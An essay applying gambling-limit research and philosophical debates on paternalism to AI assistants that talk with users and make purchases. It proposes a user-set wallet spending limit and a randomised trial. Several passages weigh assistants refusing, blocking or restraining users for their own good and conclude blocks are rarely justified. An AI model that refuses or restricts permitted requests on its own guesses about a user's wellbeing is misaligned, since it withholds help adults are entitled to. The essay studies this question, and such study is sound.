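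Approval by a majority isn't consent by everyone else. Schelling asks whether most voters may ban dessert in a dining room to discipline themselves. The people who want dessert could fairly reply that the others should just not order it. In Germany, 62% of players could likewise have set their own limit of €1,000 and left the other players alone. The best answer is that few people set a limit when the choice is left to them, as the records of voluntary limits show. That is a reason to make everyone choose a limit, perhaps with a low default and a delay before opting out. It is a weaker reason to impose a maximum on people who object.

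The objections of heavy depositors are hard to interpret because these depositors may be the people who most need the cap, or the people who enjoy gambling most and can afford it. Germany's exceptions for customers who prove their means help the second group but reduce their privacy. Schelling warns that a person's later thanks do not prove that the restraint was justified either, though Dworkin suggests that parents may restrain a child in the expectation that the child will come to see they were right. People who resented the restraint may also have left before anyone asks them about it.

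### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about users' choices

OpenAI and Anthropic both lean towards Mill's view that adults should not be restrained for their own good. OpenAI says in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that it aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company talks internally of treating adult users like adults. Anthropic wants Claude to leave people's decisions about their own safety to them, and regards moralising and paternalism as disrespectful.

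OpenAI and Anthropic both consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want right now. In August 2025 Altman wrote that it would be bad if ChatGPT nudged people away from their longer-term wellbeing without their knowing it, or if someone wanted to use it less and felt unable to. He added that people should define that wellbeing for themselves. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing and to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in their interest, but it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it.

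When we appeal to what people would endorse on reflection, we try to judge them by their own standards. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes internal paternalism, which corrects someone's judgement by a standard within their own outlook, from external paternalism, which uses a standard from outside it. The standard in the Norwegian phone calls was internal, because customers themselves said whether they planned to lose as much again.

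If a user hasn't said whether they want to be restrained, an assistant has to guess. Its guess may reflect the values of the company that trained it, even if the company wants to avoid this. An assistant that talks to someone every day can also influence what that person later endorses, so the user's later approval would be weak evidence that the assistant guessed correctly.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the proposal is not company policy. They accept that such systems could become paternalistic if they steered people in hidden ways or towards a narrow set of values. To avoid this, they separate guidance that users consent to from goals that experts impose. Some people could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions,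 and others could choose one that holds them to their longer-term aims.

This meets Mill's objection, but if assistants resemble betting sites, few users will look for the version that restrains them, and those who most need it may switch back when it becomes inconvenient. Requiring every new user to choose between the two versions would help without choosing for them. Companies could also accept duties that restrict them rather than their users, such as the fiduciary duties that Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose even for AI that reads brain signals.

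Children are the accepted exception. Mill excluded them from his principle, and OpenAI imposes on teenagers reminders that adults can avoid. Identifying children is difficult because software that estimates age will sometimes treat an adult as a child. That mistake does the adult little harm if it means an extra reminder, but more if it means losing access to information.

### Whether an assistant knows enough to judge

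Mill's practical argument was that outsiders know too little to interfere well. In some ways an assistant knows more than a casino, because a user may tell it about debts, a failing marriage or three nights without sleep, none of which appears in a betting account. But it knows only what the user has told it and usually can't check it. It often can't see what happened next either, so it may never learn that its concern was misplaced.

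Serious trouble may also be much rarer among an assistant's users than in the example above. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment. If the same share were in serious trouble, that would be 150 of every 100,000 users. The same detector would catch 120 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 other users, so about 99% of the people flagged would be fine. For restraining everyone flagged to do more good than harm, each person correctly flagged would have to gain more than about 83 times what a wrongly flagged person loses. For even half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.12% of the people who are fine, instead of 10%.

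With odds like these, an assistant that suspects trouble can justify a question or a brief remark, but hardly a block. It can ask a user who wants to bet again whether they have been trying to stop, which takes a few seconds. People can lie, as Harriet might well have done, but Feinberg's test still gives the assistant a reason to ask, because a calm answer that shows the user understands the risk is some evidence that the choice is their own.

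A refusal by one assistant interferes less than a law does because the person can go elsewhere, as they can when a friend declines to lend them money for a bet. This makes a mistaken refusal less serious, but it also makes a correct one less useful. If every major assistant followed the same rule, people would have fewer ways around it, and the rule would need a justification closer to what a law needs.

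Restraint by an assistant is easiest to justify when the user has already said what they want. When the user with the £100 clothes limit asks for a £150 coat, the assistant only has to decide which of the user's own instructions to follow, not how people should live. Holding the order until the next day also leaves the final decision with the user. The case for refusing a request for casinos outside GAMSTOP is less certain, because the person may be a journalist or merely curious. But many who ask have probably banned themselves, and the others lose little if the assistant declines to name casinos that have no British licence.

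## How far findings about gambling apply to AI assistants

Someone who tells an assistant on Monday not to let her spend more than £100 on clothes is doing much the same as Tom did when he set his deposit limit. Research on gamblers like Tom can help predict what she will do on Friday, but only if the causes of those research results are also present when people use assistants.

### What assistants share with gambling sites

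Marionneau and colleagues note that online gambling licences generally require customers to identify themselves, which lets companies track their play and hold them to a limit. An AI company knows its customers almost as well once they log in and pay. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), only American subscribers aged 18 or over with an eligible card can use ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT's agents buy things. But some assistants need no account, and people can run some models on their own computers, where no company can see what they do or enforce a limit.

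Online gambling and AI assistants are both available all night. To address this in gambling, Finland blocked deposits between midnight and 6 a.m. ChatGPT has a similar feature, Quiet Hours, but it is optional and only for teenagers.

Gambling companies and AI companies can also both see trouble as it develops. When an assistant shops for a user, however, the evidence may be split between the AI company, which has the conversation, and the payment company, which has the charges.

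Online gamblers and users of AI assistants can both switch easily to a competitor. According to the European Commission's *principles for the protection of consumers and players of online gambling services* (2014), online gamblers look for competing offers when they find the existing ones unattractive, so registration should not drive people to unregulated sites. An assistant that asks too much at set-up may also drive users away, although they will usually go to another legal product.

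### Where the comparison breaks down

A limit on shopping through an AI assistant will stop some purchases that the user would have been glad of, such as a £500 bed that lasts ten years. A gambler who loses £500 gets only some excitement for the money.

Suppose that purchases people later regret are worth only half what they cost, while the others are worth 20% more than they cost. Each dollar of regretted spending that a limit blocks saves the user 50 cents, and each dollar of good spending it blocks costs the user 20 cents. The limit does more good than harm if:

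regretted share of blocked spending × 0.50 > good share of blocked spending × 0.20

A limit that blocks purchases at random makes someone better off only if they regret more than about 29% of what they buy. If they regret a fifth, it makes them slightly worse off, but a limit that mainly stops late-night impulse purchases could help them a lot.

Most other harms from assistants cannot be measured in money. A user may lose sleep, adopt a false belief or start to rely on the assistant for every decision, and nobody can add these up or set a monthly maximum for them. Time can be counted, but a one-hour limit would interrupt a student revising for an exam as well as a lonely person avoiding friends.

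People may also find limits on conversation harder to keep than limits on spending, if talking to a chatbot is more like using media than like shopping. Lukoff and colleagues cite a study in which people who tried to resist a temptation failed about 35% of the time with shopping and 76% of the time with media such as television and social media.

Unlike a deposit limit, an assistant can also discuss its reasons. It can remind the user why she wanted a limit or ask what has changed since she set it. But she can argue back. Rewording a request for a larger deposit doesn't help a gambler, because the software only compares two numbers. An assistant interprets language, so if it refuses to help a user buy a coat, she may change its answer by saying the coat is for a job interview.

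### Which findings carry over

In the table, "strong" means assistants meet the condition that produced the gambling result. "Weak" means they meet only part of it. "Unsupported" means they don't meet it, or nobody knows whether they do.

| Inference about AI assistants | Condition behind the gambling result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Few people will turn on an optional restraint | Setting it takes effort and most people see no need | Strong |
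| A standard break reminder will stop few people | It interrupts something they want to do and one click removes it | Strong |
| A talk with the assistant will work like a phone call from a casino | A person called, had the customer's figures and could help lower a binding limit | Weak |
| A binding cap will reduce spending through the assistant | The company identifies the user and controls the payment | Strong |
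| A cap on conversation time will reduce harm | Harm rises with the amount the cap restricts | Unsupported |
| One legal maximum would suit all shoppers | Nobody needs to gamble more than a modest amount | Unsupported |
| Some people will move to products without the restraint | Close substitutes are easy to reach | Strong |
| As many will move as in gambling | Substitutes are equally close and equally tempting | Unsupported |

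The grade for low uptake covers the general pattern and not a specific percentage, because estimates vary widely. Marionneau and colleagues cite an overview in which uptake of voluntary gambling limits ranged from about 1% to 90%. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes automatic purchases that top up a user's credits, with an optional monthly limit. If OpenAI published the share of users who set that limit, it would provide a direct test of whether uptake is also low among ChatGPT users.

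Spending limits may be more popular than other restraints because they also protect people from the assistant's mistakes. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Just 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them. Someone who sets a $1,000 limit in case the assistant buys the wrong laptop has not shown a wish to spend less. High uptake of spending limits would therefore be poor evidence that people want help with their own impulses.

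Personal conversation is the most promising way to improve on pop-ups. An assistant could have the same kind of figures the Norwegian callers had and offer the same help with setting a limit. But the user could close the window, and might not feel embarrassed in front of software.

The Dutch and German results on caps depended on companies being able to refuse a payment. An assistant that makes payments can also refuse them. But a legal maximum like the Dutch €700 would make little sense for shopping, since a family's groceries might cost more than that. Linking the maximum to income would help, but Marionneau and colleagues found no European country that did this even for gambling. They suggest 5% or 10% of monthly net income as an example.

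Displacement could be greater than in gambling because so little shopping goes through assistants. Wahba cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that found AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. In the Netherlands, by comparison, licensed companies receive more than half of the money people gamble online. Someone who reaches an assistant's limit can buy directly from nearly every shop she already uses, without having to find an obscure foreign site.

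### A spending limit for an assistant that can pay

Several companies already have most of the parts for such a limit. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user sees the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. This approval step stops an assistant from buying things the user doesn't want, but it does little to prevent purchases she wants late at night and regrets in the morning, because she will approve them.

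OpenAI expects that people will later delegate purchases within limits on spending, categories or time. Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, already has a daily spending limit, but the company sets it. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill announced plans to let users set their own limits. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* also advertises a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget.

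Such a budget also needs a rule for raising it. The European Commission recommended that gamblers be able to set a deposit limit when they register, lower it immediately, and raise it only after at least 24 hours. The design below applies those rules to shopping and also requires the user to choose a limit before the assistant can pay for anything.

Nadia, an invented user, types a $400 spending limit into an empty box. The limit covers any 30-day period, so each purchase counts towards it for 30 days. In gambling, France's weekly limits cover any seven days in a row, while Greek limits follow the calendar. If Nadia's limit followed the calendar month, she could spend $400 on 31 January and another $400 the next day.

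In a normal month, the assistant buys household goods for $90, a birthday present for $60 and shoes for $110, which leaves $140. The shoes don't fit, and after the shop refunds them, Nadia has $250 left. The wallet counts each purchase as soon as she approves it. According to Link, shops can take up to seven days to finalise a charge, so if the wallet waited until then, she could approve several orders before the first one counted. In a month like this, the only inconvenience of the limit is the minute she spent setting it up.

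In a later month, Nadia has $70 left when her brother goes into hospital, and she needs a $260 flight that night. Gambling rules offer no guidance here because emergencies don't require people to gamble. But at set-up she set aside $300 for travel and pharmacies, which she can use once every 90 days. The wallet issues a card that works once, for that airline and $260. Hill describes this kind of restriction for Link.

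The reserve is available only at certain types of shop, so Nadia doesn't have to persuade the assistant that her need is real, and she can't use a false story to buy something else. The reserve raises the most she can spend in 90 days from $1,200 to $1,500. It would not cover replacing a broken fridge, because a shop that sells fridges probably sells televisions too. To buy a fridge, she would have to wait a day or use her own card.

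Four nights later Nadia wants headphones that cost $180, and she still has $70. To get around the limit, she tells the assistant that the headphones are for work and that the limit was a mistake. The assistant may accept this, but it cannot change the limit. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase already has this rule for its wallet, where only the user can set spending limits and agents cannot alter them.

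She then asks the wallet to raise her limit to $600. The increase will take effect in 24 hours if she comes back and confirms it. Connecting a second assistant doesn't let her spend more either, because the limit belongs to the wallet. Link lets people connect several assistants at once, and Stripe names Meta's Muse, Grok Bot and Instinct among those that use it. If each assistant had a separate limit of $400, she could spend $1,600 with four of them, which is the same loophole that weakens the Dutch rules.

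The shop offers to split the price into four monthly payments of $45, and the first would fit within her $70. The wallet counts the full $180 straight away and blocks the purchase. This rule adapts the Commission's advice that gambling companies should not give players credit.

Nadia still has two ways to buy the headphones. She can open a wallet with another company, unless her bank enforces the limit across all wallets. Or she can type her card number into the shop's website, which nothing in the design prevents. Link advises people to try buying without the agent if it fails at a particular shop. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), Amazon blocks outside agents, so its customers may have to buy for themselves anyway. The limit delays Nadia by a few minutes and means she can only buy the headphones by knowingly breaking her own rule,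 which may be enough to stop her on some nights.

The rules rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Everyone must choose a limit | Evidence that requiring a choice produces far more limits; judgement that shoppers will choose useful ones |
| Empty box with no suggested amount | Evidence from the bet365 trial for lower limits, but not for lower spending |
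| Reductions at once, increases after 24 hours | Judgement, which many regulators share |
| One limit across all assistants | Dutch evidence that people hold several accounts, and arithmetic |
| Any 30 days instead of a calendar month | Arithmetic |
| Full price counts at approval | Judgement, by analogy with the advice against gambling credit |
| Emergency reserve | Judgement |

The delay is central to the design, but there is little evidence on how long it should be. Marionneau and colleagues found waits of 24 hours to seven days in European gambling rules, and none of the gambling trials described earlier compared a short wait with a long one.

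### A trial that would test the design

Wahba reports that users of Walmart's assistant spent 35% more per order than the average customer. *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that people who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average. Both differences could again be due to selection, since people with a lot to buy may be more likely to use an assistant. The trial therefore needs random assignment.

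The trial would recruit people who want an assistant that can pay, and divide them at random into four groups for six months:

| Group | Assistant can pay | Limit | Wait to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only after the trial | None | – |
| 2 | Yes | None | – |
| 3 | Yes | Required | None |
| 4 | Yes | Required | 24 hours |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether assistants that make payments lead people to spend more. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show the effect of having to choose a limit, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of the delay. The analysis must count everyone in the group they started in, even people who stop using the assistant.

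The main outcome would be each person's total spending on non-essential goods, through the assistant and everywhere else. Measuring only spending through the wallet would repeat the error of studying one casino's records. Measuring the total is feasible, since OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a service that connects Americans' bank accounts to ChatGPT and tracks their spending by category. The service can also connect credit reports, which would help reveal credit cards that a participant had left out, though cash purchases would still be missing.

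With both figures, researchers could calculate how much spending had moved:

share displaced = 1 − (fall in total spending ÷ fall in spending through the assistant)

If people in group 4 spend $30 a month less than group 2 through the assistant but only $10 less in total, they are spending two-thirds of the apparent saving at other shops.

Such small effects need a large trial. Suppose participants spend $1,500 a month on non-essential goods, with a standard deviation of $1,200. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs about:

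16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people

Detecting an effect of $10 would take about 230,000 people per group. Adjusting for what each person spent before the trial could reduce this to about 83,000 per group, if earlier and later spending are closely related (a correlation of 0.8). That is still too many people to persuade to share their bank records.

A better trial would recruit people who already do much of their shopping through an assistant. If the assistant handles 40% of their spending, or $600, and the limit cuts that by a fifth, spending through the assistant falls by $120. Even if two-thirds of that $120 moves elsewhere, total spending falls by $40, which the trial could detect with about 5,200 people per group. The result would apply only to heavy users, but such a limit could also affect them most.

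Lower spending would not prove that people were better off, so researchers should take a random sample of purchases from every group and ask the buyers a month later whether they would buy the item again. They should also record overdraft fees, credit card debt and essential purchases that people missed or delayed. If group 4 spent as much as group 2 but regretted less of it, the limit would have helped. If group 4 spent less but more of its members went without medicine, the emergency rules would need to change before anyone adopted the design.

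The AI company should not run this trial, because it and the payment company could lose money if the limit works. A university or public body should assign people to groups, receive the bank records directly and publish its planned analysis before the trial starts. Companies could fund the trial through a levy like the one on British gambling companies. The contract should let the researchers publish any result and prevent the company from ending group 4 early because the company's sales have fallen.
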